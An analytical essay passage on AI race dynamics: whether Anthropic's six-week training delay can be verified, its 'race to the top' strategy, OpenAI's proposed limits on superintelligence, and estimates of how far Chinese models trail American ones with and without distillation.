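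Anthropic was also speeding up in other ways. That autumn METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, Anthropic would have made nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before, even if it had stopped all work for six weeks (2 × 46/52).

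Google showed no sign of waiting. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's recent progress to AI helping to improve itself. If Google was about level with Anthropic, the net delay from Anthropic's decision could be close to zero, because a capability arrives when the first company reaches it.

### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Readers of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) had the same worry. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the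 announcement as cover for racing, an employee would probably expose it.

There is some independent reason to believe Anthropic. In October, before selling shares to the public, it said in a prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A company can face legal action for false statements in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. But the prospectus cannot show how long Anthropic would have waited anyway.

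The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic exempts alignment and security work and decides which projects qualify. Independent evaluators have begun working inside the company and could in principle inspect its records to judge whether projects are exempted correctly, but Amodei has not said that anyone does this. In the same essay he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which Tech Trenches considers the best argument against Amodei's experiment.

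Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. ABC News reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. But investors had known about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares on the day of the essay, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the deliberate pause.

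Verification affects whether rivals hold back, as well as Anthropic's reputation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain restraint only if each soon notices when the other cheats. A rival that cannot see a pause has no reason to match it, and may speed up because it suspects the other company hasn't paused, as OpenAI apparently did in 2022.

### The race to the top

Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's better practices, and does not expect Anthropic to make AI safe mainly by slowing it down. He calls this a "race to the top" and insists that it does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. OpenAI's founders had reasoned roughly that way about Google.

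He expects it to work in several ways. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can adopt. Responsible practices attract good staff, some customers and favourable press, so rivals have a selfish reason to match them. Detailed accounts of the risks also help the public judge what companies are doing. Amodei argues that if all this works, the total risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

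The argument adds a term to the earlier condition for when a newcomer should enter a race. If the newcomer's example also lowers its rival's risk by r, entering reduces the danger when

p × (G − N) + (1 − p) × r > h,

where p is the newcomer's chance of winning, G and N are the risks if the rival or the newcomer wins, and h is the extra risk from haste. In the earlier invented example, where haste made it better to stay out, the newcomer should enter after all if its example cuts the rival's risk by about three points or more. Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm therefore depends largely on how much its rivals have changed because of it, and on how much faster they have gone.

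Rivals appear to copy some safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy comparable to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within eight months. In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

But these practices don't require a company to go slower. When safety has required them to slow down, the companies have more often copied each other's lack of restraint. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to pause only if it has a lead. It is too soon to know whether anyone will match the six-week delay.

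The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the drawbacks of this strategy outweigh its benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, it encourages others to do both. He also regards Anthropic's own standard as "woefully inadequate", so rivals that matched it would still be unsafe. He thinks a company could set an example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes in a footnote.

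Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about Amodei's evidence from recruitment. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its practices without caring much about them, so the companies they turn down may get a misleading idea of what staff want. He accepts that this would usually still do some good.

Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI questioned whether Anthropic behaves in private as it does in public. In October, Politico reported on a draft law Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The law would also have overridden some state rules, possibly including parts of a California safety law that Anthropic had supported.

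Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response to the criticism did not really address the main issue. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. They included holding back Mythos, supporting the California law and strictly limiting answers to biology questions, which rivals cite against Anthropic when selling their own models. He admitted that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. The list shows that Anthropic has sometimes accepted commercial losses for safety, but Amodei chose the examples himself, so readers can't tell from them how often the company decided the other way.

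Within days Anthropic said it would change the wording about state rules, and in November Amodei argued that federal law should let states go further. Outside criticism may therefore have affected Anthropic's position as much as Anthropic has affected the positions of its competitors.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to say the same. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building a more powerful system. For the first limit, it would have to show that it could reliably monitor what its models do.

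They proposed measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is a way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next fragment of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice between eight equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI published how its own models' perplexity had changed.

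Pachocki concedes that the measure is hard to compare across laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them. Altman and Brockman gave no numerical limit and did not say who would enforce one.

The dates suggest that OpenAI was already moving toward restraint, rather than following Anthropic's example within hours. Pachocki had called for shared measures and limits on 22 November, and OpenAI's September pause came before Anthropic disclosed its own delay in October. OpenAI's pauses may even have meant that Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. The July break-ins had frightened both companies, and both faced growing pressure for regulation, so they might have moved in the same direction without either copying the other.

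### How much the followers depend on the leader

The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how far behind its competitors are and how much they copy from it. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk examined how a slowdown in America would affect that lead.

It begins with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showing that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. Its next question is how far behind they would be if Chinese companies could not draft behind the leaders. A large part of drafting is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

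The main estimate of how far Chinese models would trail without distillation comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Judging by past improvements from computing power, that alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The institute used evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments to estimate that distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about six and a half months. Adding that to the measured gap of seven months suggests that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation.

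ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down would threaten America's lead less than many people fear. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. In the net-delay formula, the follower's share of the leader's delay would then be close to one. However, ChinaTalk acknowledges that delaying releases does not slow how fast capabilities grow inside American laboratories.

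A limit on computing power would slow American companies and shorten their lead somewhat. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, giving up half their computing power would shorten it by about three months (13 months divided by four). They would lose the whole lead only if they gave up far more, or if Chinese companies obtained many more chips.

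The calculation has several weak points. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and Chinese companies do not publish how much they rely on it. Release dates may also understate the gap, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, but that should also raise the gap without drafting from 13 or 14 months to 15 or 16. Alternatively, if computing power explains a lead of only 13 months and the true gap is nine, drafting shortens the lead by only four months.

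Chinese companies may also have caught up by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. That seems likely in general, but DeepSeek has made important improvements of its own. If efficiency explains much of the catching up, an American slowdown would do less to hold Chinese companies back.

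Those who oppose slowing down expect China to continue at about the same speed and eventually take the lead. They can point to skills in which the lead may be smaller than average, such as coding. According to ChinaTalk, that is where Chinese companies seem to have copied the most and are closest to the frontier. Coding matters for both cyberattacks and automated AI research. Lifland has the opposite objection. He believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years, so even a 14-month lead would be far too short. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

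All of this applies to American companies slowing down together. A company that slows down alone also has to compete with American rivals, which have plenty of chips and large research programmes and probably depend less on copying. A seven-month lead over China would not help Anthropic much if Google were one month behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to make copying harder by hiding most of their models' reasoning and trying to block customers who collect answers to train other models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data taken for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. Some already buy access through resellers, and customers can still see a coding model's actions when its reasoning is hidden. If the safeguards work, Chinese companies should fall further behind, but their speed would depend less on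 what American companies do, so a later American pause would slow them less.
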